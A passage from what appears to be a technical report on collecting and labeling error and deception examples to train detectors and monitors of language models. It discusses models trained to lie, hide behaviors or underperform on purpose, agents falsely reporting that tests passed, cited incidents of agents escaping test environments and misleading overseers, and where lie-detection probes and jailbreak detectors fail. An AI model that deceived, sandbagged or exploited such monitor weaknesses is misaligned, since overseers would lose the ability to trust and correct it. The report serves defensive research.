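How much a detector needs errors from the model it monitors also depends on its design. A detector that reads only text can check any model's output, so it can learn from errors that came from other sources. Critics improved after training on the rule-made errors in *OS-Oracle* and on the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT. A probe that reads a model's internal activity often works only for a particular architecture or version, and measures of a model's uncertainty generally need the probabilities from the model that wrote the text. For those detectors, wrong answers from another chatbot are a poor substitute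 for the monitored model's own.

A developer might use the same collection of errors to correct a model and to train its detector. If the correction works, the detector will have been trained on many errors that the model now rarely makes.

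## Errors whose label depends on what the model intended

A reviewer with enough knowledge can usually see from a prompt and an answer that a date is wrong or a program has a bug, but deception is harder to label. Suppose a coding model reports to a user that its program passed every test when the program failed two. The model may have misread the results, be playing a character in a story, or be lying. The sentence is identical in all three cases, so the label depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve.

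Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to "cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". This excludes mistakes, hallucinations and false statements made without intent to mislead. They concentrate on strategic deception because ordinary tests may miss it. Developers can measure flattery and train a model to flatter less, but a model that deceives on purpose might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Testing a detector of strategic deception requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that developers lack them.

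### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

A model's trained response can look like a deliberate strategy. Researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The model misleads Alice, but it may have learned only to link her name with wrong answers, without trying to influence what she believes. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened.

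A model asked to play a role may make false statements without intending to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) presents a large, human-collected honesty dataset. In one of its scenarios, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher. MASK would label the answer dishonest, though Gemini may have been writing fiction for a reader it expected to recognize it as fiction.

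A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini usually kept the new identity even after a user told it to stop role-playing. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, Gemini went back to its old identity after the same request. The researchers therefore think that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its claims to be Qwen were sincere but wrong, and a dataset that counted them as lies would mislabel them.

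### Labeling falsehoods instead of intent

A developer can avoid the question of intent by labeling every statement a model makes while believing it false. Such statements are common in deception and easier to produce than a full strategy. Smith and colleagues object that the developer still has to know what the model believes. The model with the Alice trigger might have learned that the name changes which answer is right, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood. This approach also leaves out true but misleading statements.

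*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts these limits and treats a model as believing a claim under any of three conditions: the conversation contains clear evidence for the claim, such as a tool's output; the model reliably states the claim once researchers remove the pressure to say the opposite; or the model's training required it to learn the claim.

The researchers labeled their dataset of 163,016 conversations using evidence in the conversations themselves. In most cases they took an existing truthful or deceptive answer, added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supplied a yes or no. A "yes" after a deceptive answer is false, and so is a "no" after a truthful one. By comparing the labels with Claude Fable 5's judgments, they estimated that 0.74% were wrong. Because the text determines the label, developers can reuse the examples for any competent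 model. However, the examples are almost entirely off-policy, and many of the false replies are fixed phrases that no model generated.

Other datasets have less reliable labels. In one MASK scenario, a church's staff know about rodents in the building. A model admitted that the staff knew of a pest problem, but falsely said the problem was far from the sanctuary and invented a pest control service. MASK counts this as honest because it checks only whether the model denied that the staff knew. Smith and colleagues note that such labeling mistakes matter less for MASK's main purpose, which is to compare models.

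The Liars' Bench collection includes science questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally but wrongly when the question seems dangerous. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a model check the answer key for one set of these responses. The checking model disagreed with the key for 34% of the responses labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. Some of the supposed lies may therefore be correct answers, although the checking model could also be wrong.

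### Taking labels from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, few people would dispute labeling the answer deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models but incomplete, because it labels a deceptive answer honest when the model doesn't write down its plan. A detector could then score well by recognizing talk of deception. Future models may also write out less of their reasoning, or learn to keep incriminating plans out of the text.

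Cooney and colleagues kept only lies for which the model's reasoning showed that it knew the truth. A detector that read the reasoning then had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, far above the other detectors. The researchers attribute part of this advantage to how they selected the examples.

### Models trained to deceive

Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave. These models, called model organisms, can supply many negative examples. The researchers know what behavior they trained, but not necessarily what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might now believe it is green, or might have learned the words as a reflex.

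Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many of the original teams had checked only that the bad behavior occurred, which was often enough for their purposes.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then trained 13 models of their own. For each, they wrote instructions describing a hidden behavior, such as knowing the user's gender and denying it. A base model answered about 2,000 questions under these instructions, and another model made small corrections. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained the base model on the answers, so that it behaved this way without being told to.

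To test for a belief, the researchers used tasks where the belief would affect the answer but wasn't mentioned. For example, in a French translation of "I was very pleased", the word for "pleased" has a different ending for a woman than for a man. The better of their two base models behaved as if it knew the user's gender in 78% of these tasks, compared with 49% for an earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as male.

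Three detectors that did not read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models (chance is 0.50). Training was not the only cause of the drop, because two of the three did no better than chance when the researchers used written instructions to produce the gender behavior.

The method is also partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection, so their test contains only lies that at least one method can already find.

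Hollinsworth and colleagues later obtained much better results on seven of these models and one of their own. They trained probes to detect lies from the models' internal activity, mainly using examples of falsehoods that can be identified from the text alone. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. This is good evidence that simple examples can teach a detector to find lies that can't be identified from the text alone. But asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie, worked about as well (median AUC of 0.913, versus 0.908 for the probe).

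The weakest result, an AUC of 0.63, was for a model that deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it. After they put an example of the behavior into the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. Evidence from another tool that interprets internal activity supports their explanation. Researchers need such independent evidence whenever they blame a detector's failure on the label, because otherwise no result could count against the detector.

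### Cases from real use

Errors that arise without special training are less artificial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models from Chinese developers that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they seem to have the knowledge. When asked to judge their own answers, the models identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

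This is strong evidence that the models know the truth in some contexts, but much weaker evidence of a strategy. A model could have learned to repeat an official position whenever a subject comes up, just as the other model gives wrong answers to Alice. The test by Casademunt and colleagues also covers only 90 questions, drawn from a set chosen because one of the models did especially badly on it.

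Smith and colleagues object to using real cases because these have even more possible explanations than laboratory ones. In November 2025 they also thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in ordinary use. That now seems less likely, because by October 2026 Hollinsworth and colleagues could cite incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, hacked organizations and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. Developers now have more cases to investigate, but they still have to establish what the agent believed in each one.

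### Whether simple cases teach a detector enough

The remaining option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that this works without some reliable examples of strategic deception, though they don't predict that it will fail.

Tests on simpler kinds of lie give mixed results. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled answers in 12 settings that tempt models to lie. Training models to say whether they had lied raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 for the types of lie used in training, but the AUC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for other types.

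Bad labels may be part of the reason. The first labels relied on signs such as a model changing its answer to agree with the user, but answers also change at random. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with more information. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that if some prompts changed a model's beliefs, the detector may have learned to detect the change of context instead of lying. The revised labels are also uncertain, because the researchers compared GPT-5 with one human annotator on at most ten examples per category.

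Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that different kinds of deception need different probes. To train one, they gave a model a statement of fact after an instruction to be honest, and the same statement after an instruction to be deceptive. They left out its last few words so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true and had to learn which instruction the model had received.

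They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts and settings. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They then compared a generic probe with others aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing:

| Probe | Average AUC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to be deceptive | 0.689 |
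| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterward | 0.797 |

Choosing the best probe after seeing the scores makes the last figure too high. In a fairer test, the researchers wrote new examples of 16 kinds of deception. The probe aimed at a given kind beat the generic one for 12 of them, but was among the three best probes for only eight. Several probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, also gave similar scores. The results give a developer good reason to choose a probe for the kind of deception they are most worried about, but they don't show that every kind needs its own probe.

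The generic instruction began with "Pretend you are a deceptive person", which raises the problem of role-play again. This probe often flagged harmless fiction, so it may have learned to recognize pretending. EleutherAI reports a more serious failure from a lie-detection contest, in which all five simple probes it tested gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' success with a single varied dataset suggests that Natarajan and colleagues may be too pessimistic about general detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data covered 28 groups of examples, and most of the models they tested were newer than those in Natarajan and colleagues' study. Nobody has yet varied the data, the labels and the models separately to find out which made the difference.

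### What a trustworthy label would require

Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something that helps predict behavior. If a model misleads someone to achieve a goal, its behavior should change when the lie can no longer work or no longer helps. A dog that keeps whining when its owner obviously doesn't believe it is probably acting from habit.

For the coding model that reports passing tests, the possible explanations predict different behavior (the cases are invented):

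| Explanation | The model learns that the user has the test results | The model has to build on the program itself |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic lie | Admits the failures | Repairs the program first |
| Trained reflex | Still reports success | Could do either |
| Mistaken belief | Still reports success | Builds on the faulty program |

A model playing a role should drop the claim when the user ends the story. No single result is decisive, because any change to the prompt may also change the model's beliefs or look like a new role. Researchers are also unsure what goals language models have, which makes it harder to infer beliefs from actions. Consistent results across several variations of the prompt would make a much better label than one contradiction between two answers.

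A model's confession is also not enough to establish what it intended. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviors that nobody had trained into it, 17.5% to 20% of its answers were confessions.

The label also depends on the model and the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to paying business customers and to deny doing so. The denial is a lie when the model gives it to those customers. The model behaves normally with users of the free version, so the same words may be sincere there, and the probe rarely flagged them. A developer who copies the denial into a dataset without recording the model and the context can no longer tell whether it was a lie.

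### Which sources can supply deceptive examples

User reports are a poor source of strategic lies because users don't notice the lies that work. Red teamers can provoke many false statements, but they often do so by giving the model a role or telling it to lie, which leaves its intent in doubt. Wrong answers that a model writes on request have the same problem. Perturbations can make a statement contradict the rest of a conversation, which helps train a detector of falsehoods, but the monitored model never intended the contradiction.

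Experts can establish that a statement is false, but they can rarely tell from a transcript alone why the model made it. They need access to the model to rerun the situation with different incentives and information. Models trained to deceive make these experiments easier because researchers know what they trained the models to do, but they still have to check whether a model believes a statement is false when it makes that statement.

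The most promising natural examples come from agents whose work a program can check. If an agent reports success after its tests have failed, the records show that the claim is false and may show that the agent saw the failure. Its later actions can show whether it believed the report. A developer should still record the case as a false claim, and add the label "strategic deception" only if the agent's behavior changes as expected in reruns.

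## Whether errors from today's models represent later ones

Even a correctly labeled error comes from one model at one time. Developers replace their models often but tend to keep their datasets. For example, researchers still use PRM800K, whose solutions came from a model based on GPT-4. A detector trained on an older dataset may end up monitoring a newer model that makes different mistakes.

### Three ways errors can change

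The simplest change is in how common each type of error is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of wrong dates, 80% of invented quotations and 30% of faulty inferences (all the numbers in this example are invented). Its overall recall depends on these rates and on each type's share of the errors:

recall = Σ shareₖ × recallₖ

| Error type | Recall | Share of older model's errors | Share of newer model's errors |
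|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Invented quotation | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Faulty inference | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| **Overall recall** | | **84%** | **51.5%** |

The same detector can have lower recall on a newer model's errors and still miss fewer of them, if the newer model makes fewer errors. For example, if the detector misses 16 of the older model's 100 errors in a month and about 10 of the newer model's 20, its recall falls from 84% to about 50%.

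A developer can predict this kind of drop from a small sample of the new model's errors, sorted by type. The prediction fails if the errors within a type become subtler, or if the new model makes a type of error that is missing from the old collection. A dataset of chatbot answers, for instance, has no example of an agent deleting the wrong file.

Labelers may also stop recognizing some errors. Suppose they notice none of the newer model's faulty inferences. Of every 100 errors, they label only the 10 wrong dates and 30 invented quotations, and the detector catches 33.5 of those 40, or about 84%. The developer gets the same test result as before, although the detector now misses almost half of all errors.

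### How the mix differs between real models

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) found that the mix of hallucination types differed among four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer factual questions three times and sorted the hallucinations by whether one wrong answer dominated. For example, a model answered "baseball" every time it was asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays. Repeated errors like this made up 59% to 77% of hallucinations for three of the models, but 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream.

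A common type of detector flags a question when a model's answers to it differ, so it tends to miss errors that the model repeats. On trivia questions answered by the model LLaDA, the detector's AUC was 0.96 for varying errors and 0.51, about chance, for repeated ones. The overall AUC was 0.61 because 77% of LLaDA's errors were repeated. If 30% had been repeated, as with another model, Dream, the same two scores would have given an overall AUC of 0.82.

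Part of this gap exists because disagreement between answers is used both to define the two groups and to compare them. When Darshan and colleagues used measures that didn't reuse the same calculation, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

The mix of repeated and varying errors depended on the model as well as the questions. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's errors varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. The models are roughly contemporary, so the results don't establish a trend over time, but they show that replacing one model with another of similar size can change the mix considerably.

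### The argument that negative examples go stale

The argument for replacing old negative examples is that later models make different errors, and detectors trained on the old errors do worse on the new ones because the new errors are unfamiliar, not just because they are harder to spot. If this is right, training on newer errors will restore the detectors' performance, provided someone can label them.

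There is good evidence that errors change as models improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied solutions from 15 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. Surface errors, such as self-contradiction, were rarer in more capable models. In the examples the researchers read closely, strong models often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A language model counted the errors, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the trend fits the examples the researchers read.

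### Three generations of summarizers

The best historical test of whether detectors do worse on errors from later models is AggreFact, which Tang, Goyal and colleagues assembled from nine earlier datasets in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022). In these datasets, people had labeled machine-written summaries of news articles as consistent or inconsistent with the article. AggreFact groups the summaries by the generation of model that wrote them. The oldest models predate the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The middle group is early Transformers, and the newest is BART, PEGASUS and T5.

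The table gives the balanced accuracy of four of the nine detectors, where random guessing would score 50%. CNN/DM and XSum are sets of news articles.

| Detector | CNN/DM, oldest | CNN/DM, middle | CNN/DM, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
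| ChatGPT, asked directly | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 62.6% |

On CNN/DM, the five specialized detectors scored about 10 points lower on average on summaries from the newest models than on those from the oldest. The researchers reset the threshold for each generation of models, for every detector that needed one, so an outdated threshold can't explain the drop. QAFactEval was the best of the nine detectors on the oldest models' summaries but only fifth on the newest models'. A developer could easily have missed this decline, because the oldest models wrote about 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries, so their results dominated any overall score.

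However, outdated training data does not fully explain the drop. Four ways of prompting ChatGPT, which the researchers added in a later revision, lost about 16 points on average, even though nobody had trained ChatGPT to detect the older summarizers' errors. Tang and colleagues point out that the older models made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, while the newer models' errors were subtler.

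XSum showed no such decline. Its summaries paraphrase more and contain more errors, and detectors already scored only about 50% to 68% on the oldest ones, so their scores had less room to fall. Even within one task, the age of the examples was not enough to predict how well a detector would perform.

Tang and colleagues also found that the mix of error types changed over time, but some of the apparent change may be a change in labeling. The mix differed between datasets even for the same models, and 100 summaries had conflicting labels in two datasets. The newest models in AggreFact are also far weaker than current chatbots, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what a developer should expect today.

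### Unfamiliar errors and harder ones

Developers need to know why a detector does worse on later errors, because new examples can fix the problem if the errors are unfamiliar but may do little if they are harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues' main experiment is strong evidence that difficulty matters. They asked models with no special training whether a solution was correct. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, so harder problems don't account for the difference.

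The low figure may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because both Qwen models come from the same developer and may share misconceptions. Mistakes in the answer key also make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors, since it has fewer of them. But nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Using a better verifier did not solve the problem, since GPT-4o improved the final results on strong models' solutions little more than a model with 7 billion parameters did.

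Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested unfamiliarity by changing the training data. They trained judges, models that pick the better of two answers, on mathematics problems with known solutions, pairing a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The answers in one training set came from four weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and those in the other came from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

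The researchers combined three base models with three training methods, which gave nine judges for each training set. They measured two differences:

loss on new answers = accuracy on strong models' answers − accuracy on weak models' answers, for a judge trained on weak models' answers

gain from retraining = accuracy of a judge trained on strong models' answers − accuracy of a judge trained on weak models' answers, both tested on strong models' answers

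For all nine judges, the first difference was negative and the second was positive, so newer examples helped. The gain was as high as 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge, but small for judges trained only to imitate correct verdicts.

Eight of the nine judges trained on the strong models' answers did worse on the weak models' answers, which also suggests that unfamiliarity lowers accuracy. If the strong models' answers were simply harder to judge, these judges should have done better on the weak models' answers. They were still about as accurate there as judges trained on the weak models' answers, so a team that switched to newer data would lose little accuracy on old models. The stronger group included some much larger models, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size.

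Together, these studies support a weaker version of the argument. Detectors lose accuracy partly because their examples are old, and retraining recovers some of that accuracy. But a verifier with no old examples can also fail badly on a strong model's errors, so up-to-date data is not enough to keep a detector reliable.

### When the users change

A model's inputs can also change while the model stays the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

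Retraining the detector every week largely prevented this, even when the detector labeled the new prompts itself instead of relying on new human labels. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, retraining on its own labels reduced the miss rate for the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, about the same as retraining on human labels for every earlier prompt.

The method works because most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones, but it fails when a completely new kind appears, since the detector may label the attack harmless and then train on that wrong label. The timeline is also partly reconstructed, because the researchers sampled many of the jailbreaks by their vote counts on a website where people shared them. Traffic to a real chatbot may change faster or more slowly.

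### Why some detectors work on other models

A detector would need new examples for each model if every model made its own kind of error. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some detectors needed new examples for each model and others did not.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in the output of five models from four families. When they tested each probe on text from the other models, its AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on text from its own model. A probe for a Mistral model also worked about as well when trained on errors from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on the Mistral model's own errors.

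Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite in *CHORD*. They trained detectors on the internal activity of models from two families and tested them on a third. Four established methods had average AUCs of about 0.49 to 0.52, roughly the same as guessing.

The two results are compatible because the probes read activity from different models. Obeso and colleagues ran the other model's text through the model their probe was trained on. Deng and colleagues applied a detector directly to the unfamiliar model's internal activity. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the hundredth number in one model has no fixed relation to the hundredth in another. The detector was therefore reading numbers that didn't correspond to the ones it was trained on.

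Distances between places survive a change of grid, and *CHORD* relies on a similar idea. Deng and colleagues first tried a simple measure of how two words in an answer relate to each other:

relation = e^(−|t − u| / τ) × distance between the model's representations of words t and u

Here t and u are the words' positions, and τ sets how quickly the relation weakens as the words get further apart. A detector using these relations reached an AUC of 0.62 to 0.67 on unfamiliar models, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 for one using the raw numbers. Adding relations between a model's layers and between parts of each representation raised the detector's AUC to 0.69 to 0.73. The full method, which learns which relations matter, averaged about 0.79 to 0.83 on the Llama and Qwen models.

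A developer can also avoid the problem by using a method that needs no training examples. One such method, semantic entropy, measures how much several answers to the same question vary in meaning. In the same tests, it averaged about 0.69 to 0.72, much better than an ordinary detector trained on the wrong models. But Darshan and colleagues' results suggest that methods like this will miss many errors that a model makes consistently.

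Detectors that read only text can also perform poorly on a particular model's output. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to mark exactly where errors occur in solutions by GPT-4o-mini. It also worked well on mathematics solutions from Claude-3.5-Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. But its F1 score for solutions with errors was 41.4 on Gemini-2.0-Flash, compared with 64.6 on GPT-4o-mini.

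To fix this, the researchers added Gemini's own solutions to the training data, along with examples of code from both models. The detector's score for Gemini rose only from 41.4 to 42.5 in mathematics, but from 22.4 to 68.2 on one set of programming problems. The original detector had not been trained on code, so most of the programming improvement probably came from learning an unfamiliar task. It had already been trained on mathematics, and the gain there may have been small because Gemini's errors were harder to locate or because the labels were less consistent. The researchers did not determine which.

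Similarity between models also matters, although these experiments don't isolate its effect. Obeso and colleagues used five open models from roughly the same period, and every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. The same automatic labeler marked the errors of all five models. In a separate check, it found about 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of unchanged details. If it misses a certain type of error, those errors are labeled correct in both training and testing, which makes transfer between models look better than it is.

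### Longer tasks and recent models

Most of this evidence comes from short answers, while many current models work as agents that produce long records of actions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) suggests that length alone can cause a detector to fail. Probes trained on short prompts to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks did poorly on long prompts.

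The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each score 5 and all others score 0. The average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.01 in a prompt of 10,000, so a threshold that catches the short prompt will miss the long one. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts by using the highest scores instead of an average.

Training the probes directly on long prompts worked about as well as redesigning them, but raised the cost of training more than tenfold. The redesign solved only the problem of length, and the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other changes. Even then, attackers who adapted to the probes succeeded nearly as often as before.

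These probes detect harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent's mistakes. But the same dilution could cause a probe to miss one wrong command in a record of several hundred correct ones, and a developer who has only short examples would not discover this by testing on more short examples.

Deng and colleagues' tests are more recent and include agents, though not long tasks. One of their seven benchmarks covers software tool use, and one of their models is Qwen3.5-35B, from 2026. When trained on other model families, the four established detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on that combination, while *CHORD* scored 0.85. So at least one detector trained on other models worked on a newer one. The tests don't show whether this holds for an agent that makes a small mistake early and builds on it for hours, and the consistent but wrong solutions that Zhou and colleagues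 describe are a reason to doubt it.

### Collecting errors continuously

The most direct remedy is to keep adding errors from new models. Singh and colleagues tested this by taking judges trained on weak models' answers and training them further on strong models' answers, which takes less training than starting again. For two of the three judges, this worked almost as well on strong models' answers as training a new judge. On weak models' answers, two of the three did better than judges trained only on strong models' answers, and the other did worse.

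Continuous collection always lags behind new models, because a model has to make errors before anyone can label them. Testing a model before release shortens the delay but misses errors that depend on how people will use it. The labels can also get worse as the errors become subtler. A team that uses its existing detector to choose what to label will mostly collect errors the detector can already detect, just as Piet and colleagues' detector would keep mislabeling a completely new attack.

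### Testing on models left out of training

Developers can estimate how quickly their examples become outdated by splitting their tests by model. Tang and colleagues recommend reporting results on the newest models separately. A stricter test is to train a detector only on errors from older models and test it on errors from the newest, which simulates the next release. Kramár and colleagues applied this principle more broadly by making every test set differ from the training data in some way.

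The test questions need to be new as well. Nearly all of Singh and colleagues' judges did worse on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. If a developer tests a detector on a new model's answers to the training questions, the detector will look more reliable than it is.

Holding out a model can also improve the training itself. At each step, Deng and colleagues set aside one of the training models and favored changes that also helped on that model. Without this procedure, the average AUC on Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.79 to 0.71. But held-out tests only cover changes between models that have already happened, so a detector may pass all of them and still fail if the next model differs in a new way. The newest model also tends to supply the fewest labeled errors, which makes the results on it the least precise.

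### Training against a generator of harder errors

Instead of waiting for new errors, developers can have a model invent them. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained two models against each other. A generator takes a correct step from a mathematics solution and tries to make it wrong, and a reward model judges whether the step is correct. Both started as Llama-3.1-8B and earned the following rewards:

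| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Reward for generator | Reward for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

In a method called APRM, the generator gains only from errors that fool the reward model, so it has to produce new ones as the reward model improves. This automates the repeated attacks that Wallace and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make. Half of the reward model's training examples were correct steps. The rest came from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model would still recognize old errors.

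The generator's errors became subtler during training. On a problem about rolling a die, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread one of the rules, and near the end of training it took a simple average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one.

The researchers tested the reward model, APRM, by using it to guide four solver models on five sets of mathematics problems. They report that the solvers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average with APRM than with the best earlier reward model, and 5.3 points more accurate on the JEEBench test. Simple averages of the individual scores in the paper give smaller gains, of about 2.3 and 3.1 points.

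Juneja and colleagues also report that the earlier reward model, whose training data did not adapt, hurt results with a stronger solver. They give its average with Gemma-3-27B as 7.6 points below that of a prompting method that needs no reward model. But its listed scores were higher than the prompting method's on four of the five tests and only 0.9 points lower on the fifth, so that average must be wrong. The experiment supports a modest benefit from training on errors that keep getting harder, but it doesn't show that a fixed set of errors stops working when the solver improves.

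The generator also misses some kinds of error. APRM accepted a solution that applied the Alternating Series Test, a rule for deciding whether certain infinite sums converge, to a series whose terms did not alternate. It made a similar mistake with another theorem. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced errors of this kind, perhaps because it was too small. In their experiments, enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the reward model, which fits this explanation.

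A larger generator would make training more expensive, and it already costs more than training on a fixed dataset. It would also rely more on the program that checks whether an altered step is wrong. That program compares the step's wording, names, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, so it could mislabel a correct step that takes a different route. Because the generator is trained only to produce errors that the current reward model misses, nothing ensures that those errors will resemble the ones a later model makes while trying to solve the problem.

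## What a usable example costs and how many errors remain unfound

Each new model makes part of an error collection outdated, so developers have to keep paying for new examples. To spend that money well, they need to know what a usable example from each source costs and how many kinds of error they still haven't found.

### The cost of one usable example

Developers pay for candidates, and some candidates turn out to be good answers or have the wrong label. The real cost is therefore

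cost per usable example = (cost of producing one candidate + cost of checking it) / share of candidates that are real errors with correct labels

For Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming collection, Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, so each success cost about $4.30 to $5.40 before anyone reviewed it.

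The review can cost more than the attack. Suppose three reviewers each spend two minutes (an invented figure) on every conversation at $20 an hour, the rate workers on Upwork received. Their review adds $2 per conversation. If they uphold four out of five claimed successes and find no others, a usable example costs $12.50 to $13.90. Reviewing only the claimed successes would reduce this to about $7.90 to $9.30, but the developer would miss any harmful reply that the attacker didn't recognize.

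Wrong labels raise the cost further. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label errors of 6% to 21% in existing datasets. If a developer's negative examples are mislabeled at the same rate, each usable one costs 6% to 27% more than it seems to. When real errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as they did for the bug detectors, and each usable example then costs much more.

### Why natural errors become more expensive

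An expert looking for errors in ordinary answers has to read the good answers too. If a review takes time t and a share p of answers contain an error, then

time per error = t / p

OpenAI's contractors took a median of fifty minutes to review the code in each answer. At fifty minutes per answer, if reviewers caught every error, finding one would take 100 minutes when half of the answers contain an error, and 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, when only 1 in 200 does. The true figure is higher because reviewers miss errors. The total also depends on the mean review time rather than the median, and a few very long reviews can raise the mean.

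Constructed errors mostly avoid this problem. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs partly because many real answers contain no serious problem and are therefore less useful for training a critic. But constructed errors can also become more expensive. A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time has about a 27% chance of passing the contractors' check, so a contractor has to write an average of 3.7 such bugs to get one accepted.

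Successful attacks have probably become more expensive too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts in a public contest, or about 3.4%. In a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 8,648 attacks succeeded in 271,588 chats, or 3.2%. At that rate and Anthropic's 2022 price per conversation, each success would cost $47 to $60. The drop from 35% doesn't measure how much models improved, because the contests set specific targets, while Anthropic's workers chose their own and rated themselves. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* gives more direct evidence from more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, where success fell sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker.

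Developers can spend less on review by having people check only the answers that a critic flags. Reviewers found serious problems four times as often in the "flawless" answers that OpenAI's critic had flagged, so if each check takes the same time, finding each error takes a quarter as much reviewer time. This helps only with errors that the critic can find.

### Current prices

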